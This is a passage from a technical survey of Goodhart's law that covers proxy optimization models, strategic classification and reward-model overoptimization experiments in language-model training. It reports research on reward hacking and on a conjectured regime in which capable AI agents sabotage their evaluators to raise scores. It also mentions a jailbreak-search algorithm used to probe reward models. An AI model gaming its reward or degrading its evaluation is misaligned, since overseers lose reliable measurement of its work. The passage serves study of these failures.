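Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. V is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the others at 7 each, so V is 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, V rises to 20, at which point all four attributes equal 5. If no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and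 the other two at 0. V is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. They also proved that V eventually falls below any level one cares to name, given two conditions:

- Moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, the feasible states with V above any given level form a compact set.) Diminishing returns can produce this. If two attributes traded one for one forever, a gain in the measured one could always pay for the loss in the other.
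- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The recommender example can't become arbitrarily bad, because the cap on squares keeps every attribute within 10 of zero.

One remedy in this model is to require the system to leave the omitted attributes exactly as it found them. If the proxy otherwise matches V, any gain in U is then an equal gain in V. Holding those attributes fixed would not correct a noisy measurement, so here the regressional and extremal categories call for different fixes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that a large and unknown set of attributes is hard to protect. They propose instead that a person keep updating the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the moment. This guarantees improvement only if the system works slowly enough and never wastes resources. If it might waste resources, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately.

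An author comment on *when is goodhart catastrophic*, a post about heavy-tailed error, credits this work with formalizing extremal Goodhart. The label fits only loosely. V starts to fall when all four attributes are at 5, which is not an extreme value for any of them. The system also gets there by changing the world, which Manheim and Garrabrant would call intervention. But the failure doesn't look causal either, because revenue and engagement are part of the goal, and raising them raises V if nothing else changes.

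### Causal: observing a value and setting it

Of the three categories, the causal one can be defined most precisely, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation. E[V | U = u] is the average value of the goal V among cases where the proxy U happens to equal u. E[V | do(U = u)] is the average value of V after somebody sets U to u. A causal failure occurs when the first quantity rises with u but the second rises less or not at all.

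Manheim and Garrabrant drew a diagram for each of their three causal subtypes, with arrows from cause to effect and shading on the variable that the regulator sets. In metric manipulation, the regulator sets U itself. In the intermediary case, V causes some variable S, which causes U, and the regulator sets S. Either action can raise U as high as the regulator likes, while V stays at its old average and becomes independent of U.

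In the shared-cause diagram, arrows run from S to both U and V. Suppose S has a variance of 4, and U and V each equal S plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The correlation between U and V is then 0.8. If the regulator fixes S at a high value, the correlation falls to zero because only the noise still varies. But V has risen with S, so the regulator has achieved its goal and has only lost the ability to use U to choose among the remaining cases. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the overall outcome need not be worse. This would not be a failure under Garrabrant's 2017 definition, in which the goal fails to respond.

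Further diagrams show a regulator who misunderstands the causes but only selects. In one, the regulator believes that U and V are directly linked, when S causes both. These cases fall under Manheim and Garrabrant's rule that selection alone never produces a causal failure.

The rule holds because the result of selecting on U depends only on the joint distribution of U and V, and different causal diagrams can produce the same joint distribution. With the variances above, a case with U = 5 has an expected V of 4 whether S drives both or V drives U. A regulator with the wrong diagram therefore makes the same choice and gets the same result as one with the right diagram, which is ordinary regressional shrinkage. The mistake can lead to an extremal failure when S no longer varies. Suppose general ability drives scores in both maths and languages, and a school admits only pupils of the same general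 ability. Choosing the best mathematicians among them will not produce better linguists. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a change in regime.

### Adversarial: hijacking somebody else's selection

Manheim and Garrabrant named their first adversarial model after Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it. The regulator's proxy is U = V + X, as before. The agent knows this proxy and has its own goal, W. Before the regulator chooses, the agent selects cases with high values of its own metric, M = W · X.

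In a small version of the model, V, W and X are each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. M is positive when W and X have the same sign, so the agent keeps the cases where both are 1 and those where both are −1. This step alone gains the agent nothing, because W still averages zero. The regulator then takes the cases with the highest U, which have V = 1 and X = 1. All of these cases have W = 1. Without the agent's step, half of them would have had W = −1.

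The regulator loses nothing here, because all the errors are the same size. If X is normally distributed, M is highest where X is large in either direction, so the agent's selection tends to leave larger errors. The regulator's choice then depends more on error and less on V, and the damage to the goal is regressional.

Manheim and Garrabrant state that W and M are uncorrelated over all cases when X is normal with mean μ and variance σ². This is true only if μ is zero. When W and X are independent,

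Cov(W, W · X) = Var(W) · E[X].

If W is standard normal and X has a mean and variance of 1, the correlation between W and M is about 0.71 before the regulator acts. If the mean of X is −1 instead, the correlation is −0.71. Manheim repeated the claim in *Multiparty Dynamics*, again with an unrestricted μ. The mechanism still works after the correction. If V, W and X are independent standard normals, the correlation between W and M starts at zero. Among the top 1% of cases by U, the average X is about 1.9 and the correlation is about 0.93.

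Manheim's real-world example is the energy company Enron. Electricity markets set prices with a known formula, so Enron could plan power plant maintenance to move prices in its favor, and it did so legally. In a related model, the opponent knows which cases the victim measures badly and steers the victim towards them, so the victim's highest readings come from noise.

### People who respond to a score

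Computer scientists have studied a similar problem called strategic classification. People know the rule f used to score them, and each can change their features x at some cost. They choose the change a that maximizes f(x + a) − c(a; x), their new score minus the cost of the change. In the original version, as *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes it, changing the features never changes the true outcome, so every change only games the rule. The paper drops this assumption, so its learning algorithm has to anticipate both how people will change their features and how those changes will affect real outcomes.

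*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses causal models to separate gaming from improvement. A rule incentivizes improvement if people's responses to it raise the average V, and gaming otherwise. For example, an employer's reward for contributing to open-source software improves skill if contributing makes people better engineers, but not if contributing is merely an effect of skill.

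Rewarding a proxy that does not cause the goal does not always lead to gaming, as a counterexample from Miller and colleagues shows. Suppose practice raises skill V, skill raises a test score U, and an employer looks only at U. Applicants can raise U directly by learning tricks, or they can practice. If practicing does not change how hard it is to raise U, an applicant might raise U by 1 with tricks alone, leaving V unchanged. If practice makes a higher score easier to reach, the same applicant might raise U by 1 and also practice by 0.5, which raises V by 0.5. The causal graph and the employer's rule are identical in both cases, so an experimenter who sets U by hand and sees no change in V has not shown that rewarding U will fail.

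Miller and colleagues also proved that designing good incentives is at least as hard as finding out what causes what. Their proof supposes a method that always finds an incentive for improvement if one exists, and applies it to two variables, one of which is known to cause the other. The second variable is the goal, and people can change only the first. If the method finds an incentive, the first variable causes the second; otherwise, the second causes the first. The proof assumes that some change to a cause can always raise the average of its effect.

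*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) objects that calling an observable feature causal or non-causal is sometimes meaningless, because people often act on things the classifier cannot see. For example, an exam score may rise because a pupil studied or because the pupil saw the questions in advance, and only studying involves learning.

The most quantitative model of the adversarial category is Hennessy and Goodhart's, in which the training data are honest and people start manipulating only once they face the finished formula. Suppose the formula gives a feature the weight β, and exaggerating that feature by m costs m²/2. Each extra unit of exaggeration is worth β, so people exaggerate until the marginal cost, m, equals β, which inflates the prediction by β². With several features, the total inflation is the sum of the squared weights, which is also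 the penalty that ridge regression uses to keep weights small for different reasons. Spreading the weight across features therefore makes a formula harder to game. Weights of 3 and 1 inflate the prediction by 10, while weights of 2 and 2 inflate it by 8.

If exaggerating has negligible costs up to a certain amount and prohibitive costs beyond it, everyone exaggerates by that amount. The inflation is then proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is the penalty in another standard method, the lasso. Hennessy and Goodhart found that neither penalty is appropriate when the cost depends on the percentage by which people exaggerate. The model makes the testable prediction that, with quadratic costs, halving a weight should cut the inflation from that feature to a quarter.

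### Gaming an evaluator and degrading it

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) instead divides the behavior of AI agents into two regimes. In the "Goodhart regime", the evaluator is fixed and the agent shifts effort towards the aspects of quality that the evaluator measures. In the "Campbell regime", the agent also puts effort into making its work harder to evaluate.

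They proved that in the first regime an agent neglects whatever the evaluator doesn't cover. The agent in their model cares partly about the score and partly about real quality. Suppose quality has two equally important aspects, each improving with the square root of the effort put into it, and the evaluator measures only one. If the agent gives the measured aspect an effective weight of 1.5 and the other 0.5, it puts 90% of its effort into the measured aspect, although an even split would be best. Total quality is then about 11% below its maximum. It still rises as the agent's resources grow, whereas in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model the system takes resources away from the neglected attributes and can leave people worse off than before.

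Wang and Huang present the second regime as a conjecture. They expect a capability threshold, B*, below which the agent puts all its effort into its work because that still yields a higher return. Above it, returns to honest effort have diminished so much that some sabotage of the evaluation becomes worthwhile. Greater capability could then make outcomes worse for a while. They have not proved that a single threshold exists in general. If they are right, broader evaluation helps in the first regime but may be self-defeating in the second, where the agent can undo it faster than people can extend it.

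Wang and Huang's Campbell regime differs from Manheim and Garrabrant's Campbell's-law model, despite the shared name. In the Campbell's-law model, the agent changes which cases reach the regulator and leaves the proxy alone, so that model would belong to Wang and Huang's Goodhart regime. A weaker evaluator also does not always imply an adversary. Wang and Huang assume that evaluation loses coverage as agents become more capable, simply because more complex work is harder to assess.

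### A common framework

Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* tries to bring all these failures into one causal framework. An optimizer can be wrong about which variables affect which (structure), the form of those effects (function), or the distribution of chance influences (randomness). Each mistake can arise in three ways, which makes nine combinations. The optimizer may have learned something false, the world may have changed afterwards, or the optimizer's own action may have changed it.

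Garrabrant's four categories fit this grid unevenly. Mateusz treats causal Goodhart as an error of structure and extremal Goodhart as a special case of an error of function. Regressional Goodhart is also a matter of structure, represented by a direct link from the action to the measurement that bypasses the goal. Adversarial Goodhart is one way the world can change between learning and acting, so it describes how a mistake arose rather than what the mistake was about.

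Mateusz claims that the grid is complete. This is close to true by definition, because an optimizer that knew every relevant relation and could do the calculations would choose the best available action. Garrabrant's four categories could still be incomplete, and he claimed only that there were at least four. Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics* describes a case that does not fit neatly into any of them. Several fishing fleets each take a catch that would be harmless alone, but their combined catch makes the fish population collapse. The relation between catch and benefit changes regime, as in an extremal failure, but no fleet causes the change alone. The fleets need not be adversaries, since the same thing can happen to agents that are trying to cooperate.

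The categories are not mutually exclusive. Suppose a scout assumes normal errors, but the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of ability. Under the heavy-tail theorems, this is a regressional case. Manheim and Garrabrant's discussion of overlooked causes suggests that it is model insufficiency, and therefore extremal, whenever the extra influence has a different distribution from the error assumed by the regulator, here the scout. In Mateusz's grid it is an error of randomness. On Manheim and Garrabrant's account, two scouts with the same data and the same disappointing player could belong in different categories because they had assumed different error distributions.

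*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* attributes part of the difficulty to how the categories are defined. Garrabrant defined most of his categories by statistical relations but the adversarial one by the presence of an agent, which makes it hard to show that the four don't overlap or that they cover every case. If other agents work only through the other three mechanisms, as Manheim argued again in reply, an observer should record both how the link between U and V failed and who caused it to fail, because a single label leaves one of these out.

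No joint mathematical treatment exists yet. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi name causality as a central question in formalizing the law. The theorems about tails cover selecting cases that are already above a threshold, so a joint treatment would also need theorems about pushing cases above it.

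## Reward-model experiments and the shape of overoptimization

Experimenters must measure both the goal and the proxy to find out what kind of error real proxies make. The goal in training a language model is usually human approval, but it is expensive to collect enough human judgments to plot how approval changes as optimization increases. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model in place of people. Their experiments are the most direct early application of the taxonomy to data.

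### A large reward model as the goal

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the gold model and treated its score, the gold reward, as the goal V. A language model wrote pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, and the gold model marked the better answer in each pair. The researchers made 100,000 comparisons, set aside a tenth for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

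The answer with the higher gold score won every comparison, so the labels contained no random mistakes. The proxies erred because they were smaller than the gold model and were trained on a limited number of comparisons. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

One of the instructions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores for single questions fluctuate like this, and a smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions.

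The design leaves out failures that occur when human labellers prefer answers that only look good, because the gold model's judgment is correct by definition.

### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 6 nats when n is 1,000 and 10 nats when n is 60,000. They set the original model's average gold reward to zero and found that the average gold reward R followed these curves:

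- **Best-of-n:** R = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the data. A larger α makes the climb steeper, while a larger β makes the decline earlier and sharper. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (One chart's caption mislabels this distance, α/(2β), as the highest gold score.) If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. It returns to zero when d is 5, which would take about 200 billion. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1.

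Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with proxy size, so a single α fitted all the proxies. The size of the language model being optimized mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

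### A forecast, and labels added afterwards

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the curve predicted the gold reward well. This was an advance prediction, but over a smaller range than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, because d rises only from 2.4 to 3.2. They also fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to the early part of training and compared it with the later part, but they had already seen the later data when they chose the curve's form.

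The forecast only extends a curve, so it doesn't depend on the four Goodhart categories. Gao and colleagues later used the categories to interpret the two constants, α and β. Proxy reward rises roughly linearly with d, so they interpreted the difference between that line's slope and α as the regressional loss, the part of the apparent gain that is only noise. They attributed β mostly to extremal failure, in which optimization produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where the proxy is less reliable. They expected causal failures to look like regressional ones in these experiments, and thought the models were too weak for adversarial ones. Even under their interpretation, then, α and β could separate at most two groups of failures.

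The reading of α has two further weaknesses. Gao and colleagues found that a straight line fitted the best-of-n proxy scores poorly, so the slope they wanted to compare with α is not well defined. They also rescaled each proxy after the experiments so that its confidence matched the gold model's on held-out data. If normally distributed noise were the only problem, a perfect rescaling would correct for it, as a Bayes estimate does for the basketball scout. Proxy and gold scores would then rise together, and any remaining difference between their slopes would need another explanation.

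### What a falling gold reward rules out

Independent errors like the clerk's typing mistakes can also make gold reward fall, so the fall alone does not show that β is an extremal effect. A fall below the starting level would be stronger evidence, because independent errors cannot cause that under best-of-n.

The best-of-n curve implies that gold reward falls below zero once d exceeds α/β and then keeps falling without limit. But this is mostly extrapolation, because at n = 60,000 the curve is below zero only for a proxy whose gold reward had peaked by about n = 32.

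In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) ran best-of-n selection on a task where the goal was easy to check. The candidates were short programs built from six arithmetic operations. The gold reward was the share of eight test cases a program got right, and the proxy was a simple regression on which operations it contained. Gold reward started at 0.079, peaked near n = 512 and fell to 0.104 at n = 2,048. Because gold reward was still above its starting level, independent error could account for the decline.

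In a larger set of about ten billion programs, the decline almost disappeared. With a weak proxy, gold reward fell from 0.191 at n = 256 to 0.184 at n = 4,096, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a stronger proxy, it was still rising at n = 4,096. Optimizing a learned proxy therefore does not always make gold reward rise and then fall, at least at the optimization pressures people have tried.

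### The tails of reward models

Heavy-tailed independent error is the main alternative to the extremal explanation, so Kwa and colleagues checked whether reward models have heavy tails. They measured the distribution of proxy scores, because observing the error itself would require knowing the true goal. A light-tailed proxy strongly suggests a light-tailed error, since otherwise equally extreme values of the goal would have to cancel the extreme errors, which is possible but unusual.

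The experiments used two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Each scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Starling also scored 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by the chat model Llama 2.

Pythia's scores for random text looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for Llama's text. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, with one outlier, and a standard estimate of tail weight was about 0.20 among the highest values but unstable. Taken at face value, 0.20 corresponds to a power law with exponent 5, which is heavy enough to make V fall in Kwa and colleagues' simulations. They gave more weight to the result for Llama's text because developers start from a working language model, not from random tokens.

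Random samples seldom reach the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring text with an algorithm designed to find prompts that break a model's safeguards. After 1,000 steps, the best text it found scored 2.24. Llama was so unlikely to write this text that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13.4 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Keeping only the best of every 630,000 or so ordinary responses would use the same KL divergence and raise the reward much more. Heavy tails are dangerous when a model can reach enormous scores with little KL divergence, which this text would not allow.

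Kwa and colleagues' training run with a bonus for the word "the" did produce such scores, at a target KL divergence of only 0.5 nats. They caution that this depended on their settings and that capping the reward would have prevented it.

The proxies that Gao and colleagues used probably had light tails too, judging by how their scores grew. If a proxy's scores are normally distributed, the expected best-of-n score rises by about a third between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000, almost in proportion to d. If the chance of a score above x shrinks like 1/x³, the expected score roughly quadruples over the same range. Gao and colleagues found growth close to linear in d, with a slight downward bend for best-of-n. This counts against a suggestion by Kwa and colleagues that OpenAI's reward models, unlike the open ones, might have had heavy-tailed errors.

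### What light tails leave open

The light-tail theorem implies that a lasting decline needs some cause other than light-tailed independent error. Extremal failure is an obvious candidate, but the argument for it is weaker than it looks because of questions about the theorem, the measurements and the alternative explanations.

The theorem describes only the eventual outcome, so it does not exclude a temporary fall along the way. The clerk's errors caused such a fall even though they had no tail. Only log-concave error rules one out, and a plot of the tail cannot establish that the error is log-concave.

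A sample of 16,000 also gives little information about scores that occur once in 100,000 responses, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

Ruling out independent error does not establish extremal failure, which is only one kind of dependent error. A reward model may also overrate ordinary bad answers, as Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained small Qwen and Llama models against proxies from the same two families and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold reward. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, responses that adopted it got about the same proxy reward as responses that did not, but their gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. The proxy's error was therefore larger where the gold reward was lower. This was true before any optimization, so responses moving outside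 the proxy's usual range cannot explain it.

The share of proxy gain without a matching gold gain also grew during training. In one run it rose from 7% after 50 steps to 39% after 600, and across the four pairings of model and proxy the final share ranged from 41% to 66%. Normally distributed independent error would have kept the share constant. Gold reward mostly levelled off instead of falling, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, gold reward fell slightly from its peak, by 0.067 standard deviations.

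Gao and colleagues had found the penalty less useful. In their setting, it worked like early stopping and did not raise gold reward at a given KL divergence. These findings are compatible, since a policy that stops before the decline also shows a plateau.

### Reweighting old labels

An intervention gives better evidence for the extremal reading than ruling out the alternatives does. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) assume that a reward model cannot match human judgment everywhere. Training therefore fits the reward model as closely as possible to the answers in its data, which the original language model generated. As optimization changes the language model, a different fit would suit its new answers better. Even unlimited labels on the original model's answers would not close this gap.

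Their remedy keeps the old comparisons but weights each one by the probability that the current model would write both answers, divided by the probability that the original model would. They retrain the reward model with these weights, continue optimizing, and repeat. On a summarization task and a chatbot task, the final models were better than those from standard training, even though the method used no new labels.

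This result fits what Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, in which a simplified model fits the observed range and fails beyond it. Reweighting makes the reward model more accurate on the outputs the policy now produces. It adds no information and usually makes estimates noisier, so it should not have helped if random noise had been the main problem. Ackermann and colleagues were testing a training method, not the taxonomy, but their comparison isolates the suspected mechanism more cleanly than the shape of a curve can.

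### The forecast for fresh feedback

The extremal reading of β also leads to a forecast. Suppose developers divide training into k rounds. At the start of each round they collect new comparisons of the current model's answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, so that each round covers d/k. One round then adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold reward, and all k rounds together give

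R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Using k rounds instead of one raises the gold reward by βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, the gold reward is 3.1 with one round, 5.2 with two, 6.4 with three and 7.3 with four. Fresh feedback thus offsets part of the β loss, though each extra round adds less, and it does not change the α term. It should therefore help against extremal failure but not regressional failure.

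The second half of this forecast is more an assumption than a result, because the derivation holds α fixed, though new labels might well reduce a reward model's noise too. The formula is also least reliable for short rounds. The reinforcement-learning curve is infinitely steep at d = 0, so under the formula gold reward grows without limit as k increases. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds but did not say how many.

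*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives a reason to collect new labels, however accurate the formula is. Moya and colleagues studied training with a fixed verifier, a program that accepts or rejects each response and sometimes accepts a wrong one. They proved that the training record is statistically the same whether the accepted responses are all correct or some are wrong. No amount of data from that verifier can therefore reveal its errors, and no method using only that data can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. Labels from an outside check can reveal the errors. The success of Ackermann and colleagues with old comparisons is consistent with this proof, because those comparisons recorded the preferences that the reward model was supposed to learn.

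### Four rounds of feedback

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is the closest test of the forecast. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the language model had 410 million. They ran four rounds, each with preferences on 1,000 instructions, and repeated most versions of the experiment eight times.

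In the first round, gold reward collapsed to negative values once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, provided each round restarted from the original language model. The gap between proxy and gold reward shrank from round to round, but a small amount of overoptimization remained. Most methods gained little after the third round. The direction of these results matches the forecast, and the diminishing gains are consistent with a logarithmic relationship.

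The best results came from pooling the labels of all rounds, which by the fourth round meant four times as much data. Part of that improvement may have nothing to do with freshness, since Gao and colleagues had already found that more data raises gold reward. A more telling comparison is the version that used only the newest labels. The amount of data was then the same in every round, and the collapse at high divergence still disappeared. (Wolf and colleagues could afford only four repetitions of this version.)

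They also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. In every round, the two diverged again once the policy had moved beyond the kind of answers in the newest training data, as one would expect from extremal failure.

In their formula, Gao and colleagues assumed that each round continues from where the last one ended, but continuing worked badly in these experiments. A policy that had overoptimized in the first round did so again in the second, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its answers had become too uniform for further training to improve them. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice, but the distances then no longer add up as the formula requires. Shorter rounds that stop before gold reward declines might make the assumption hold, and Wolf and colleagues recommend early stopping for this reason.

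Nobody has tested the part of the forecast about α in these experiments. Wolf and colleagues plotted gold reward against KL divergence but did not estimate α and β for each round. If Gao and colleagues are right, the curves of successive rounds should start out alike and separate only later. If new labels also reduce noise, the curves of later rounds should rise more steeply from the start.

### Where the labels come from

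Reddy and Karmakar updated a reward model far more often. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model to solve Python problems for 400 steps. The gold reward came from running each program's tests. The reward model was a regression on features of the code, which they first fitted to 1,600 programs written by the original model. In two of the runs, they refitted it every 25 steps on new labels for 10% of the recent programs.

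| Source of reward | Final proxy reward | Final gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, never updated | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Reward model, updated with labels from an AI judge | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Reward model, updated with test results | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Test results for every program | 0.460 | 0.460 |

Without updates, gold reward rose to 0.617 and then fell to 0.063 as the model settled on short, degenerate fragments. The reward model's average score at the start was 0.44. Because the reward model was a regression fitted to the original model's programs, its scores for them should be about right on average, so gold reward probably started near 0.44 too. A fall so far below that level is hard to explain by independent error, although the proof about starting levels covers selection such as best-of-n and does not strictly apply to reinforcement learning.

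Fresh feedback clearly helped, and its quality mattered. The AI judge's labels differed from the test results by 0.32 on average. But the table reports one run of each kind, and the model with no updates ended 1.35 nats from the original, while the one updated with test results ended only 0.096 nats away. The forecast compares gold reward at equal distances, but here some of the benefit may have come from the model moving less.

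Reddy and Karmakar also compared labels for the programs the proxy currently ranked highest with labels for random programs. If a proxy's important errors are in the programs that optimization moves toward, labels for top-ranked programs should improve it more. In their larger artificial domain, 300 of these labels improved the proxy more than 3,000 random ones. On human-written Python code, with a single proxy for all problems, this advantage disappeared. With 720 labels each, the random ones gave a slightly better proxy, scoring 0.170 against 0.147 on a measure where a perfect proxy scores 1. They tested whether the proxy was too poor to pick useful cases and whether its picks were too narrow, and found support for neither explanation.

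Developers can also use fresh gold scores directly, without retraining anything. Wang and colleagues audited a random share of responses during training. They replaced the proxy reward of each audited response with its gold reward, and subtracted a fine if the proxy had overrated it by more than a set amount. Frequent audits with smaller fines worked better than rare audits with heavy fines. Raising the audit probability from 2% to 20%, while reducing the fine to keep the product of the two constant, improved the model's win rate by about 4 percentage points, as scored by AI judges. Rare audits with heavy fines barely beat no audits.

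### When retraining makes things worse

Retraining a reward model on the policy's answers can also reinforce the model's errors instead of removing them. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy influences the reward it will later receive, because its answers become the next reward model's training data. Standard training ignores this influence. The policy moves towards answers that the current reward model overrates, and the next one is trained on them.

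They demonstrated this with a small neural network as the reward model and a goal with a single sharp peak in ten dimensions. After every policy update, they trained the network on its 50 most recent examples. The policy first approached the peak and then drifted away, despite thousands of rounds of feedback with the true values. This failure was particularly likely when the network was too small to represent the goal, and larger networks often did much better. Wolf and colleagues also got better results from their larger reward models. It is therefore unsafe to assume a constant β when the reward model is too small.

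Gauthier and colleagues propose a correction that lowers the score of answers the reward model currently overrates. They tested it on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with a reward model in which only the final layer was trained. On 817 questions, a model trained with a correction that used the true preferences when choosing answers beat the standard model in 63% of the comparisons that had a winner. A version that instead estimated the errors from successive reward models won 55%. Both figures compare two ways of training with repeated feedback, so they show that standard retraining could be improved, not that it did worse than leaving the reward model unchanged.

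## Experiments in small environments where the true reward is known

In a small simulated environment, experimenters can write down the goal V exactly and calculate how well any behavior achieves it, whereas a gold reward model only stands in for human judgment. In the simplest environments, experimenters can also show geometrically why V can fall.

### Blending two random rewards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. An agent in one of a finite number of states chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

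They used four kinds of environment: plain grids of up to 14 × 14 squares, grids with a cliff along the bottom, branching trees, and environments of up to 512 states with random transitions. In each one they drew two random reward functions, V and W. V was the goal, and they built ten proxies by blending in some of W:

U = (1 − t)V + tW, with t between 0 and 1.

A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and these numbers form a vector. Karwowski and colleagues measured how far a proxy was from the goal by the angle between their vectors, after removing any component that doesn't affect how policies rank. At an angle of zero, the proxy and the goal rank all policies identically. Two random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the average of two of equal length lies about 45° from each.

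They applied optimization pressure in two ways. One method gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly and gradually shrinks the bonus. The other picks actions with probabilities that increasingly favor those with the highest proxy value. With either method, the agent starts by acting randomly and ends with the best policy for the proxy. They rescaled V so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, and defined the drop as the highest V at any pressure minus V at full pressure.

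V dropped in 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points (one for each proxy under each of two methods). This percentage includes drops of any size, and most were small. In one follow-up series with random environments, the average drop was about 0.03. The percentage also depends on the mix of environments and blends, so it doesn't estimate how often V would drop in real systems.

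### Three policies in a triangle

To see why V can fall, we can represent each policy as a point whose coordinates count how often it takes each action in each state, again discounting later visits. The policy's return is the sum of each count times the reward for that action in that state, so it rises steadily as the point moves in the direction of the vector of rewards. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat sides, and its corners correspond to policies that never act randomly.

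The smallest interesting case has one state and three actions, so the polytope is a triangle with policies A, B and C at its corners. Suppose their proxy returns are 0, 0.8 and 1, and their true returns are 0, 1 and 0.2. The angle between the proxy reward and the true reward is then 60°.

An agent that starts in the middle of the triangle plays each policy a third of the time, and its V is 0.40. Moving in the proxy's direction shifts probability from A to B and C. V rises to 0.56 by the time A's probability reaches zero, when the agent is on the edge between B and C. From there, it can raise U only by moving along that edge towards C, which lowers V to 0.2.

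A smoother optimizer, which weights each policy by exp(pressure × U), gives a similar result:

| Pressure | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean U | Mean V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 7% | 37% | 55% | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 27% | 73% | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 12% | 88% | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Moderate pressure mostly removes A, which is bad by both measures. Stronger pressure replaces B with C.

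In a larger environment the path runs into many walls, and V may start to fall at any of them. V can fall at a wall only if the angle between proxy and goal is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the wall. In the triangle those angles are 60° and about 11°. Karwowski and colleagues proved that, on the path that raises the proxy fastest, each new stretch raises the proxy by no more per unit of distance than the last. The agent therefore meets later walls more nearly head-on, which makes a fall in V more likely.

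### Stopping before the turn

Karwowski and colleagues used this geometry to derive a rule for when to stop. A developer who knows that the angle between proxy and goal is at most θ should stop once the next step would raise the proxy by less, per unit of distance, than sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. A step would lower the value of some goal within the angle θ exactly when its gain falls below that threshold. If the gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, stopping there gives the highest guaranteed V of any point on the path.

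At the edge of the triangle, the proxy gain per unit of distance falls to 0.19 of its earlier value. This is below sin 60° (0.87), so the rule stops optimization there, with V at 0.56 instead of 0.2.

The rule can also stop an agent that should have continued. Suppose the true returns of B and C were 0.2 and 1. The angle would be only 38°, but the rule would still stop the agent at the edge, with V at 0.64. Continuing would have raised V to 1. The rule lets the agent continue only if the developer knows the angle is below about 11°.

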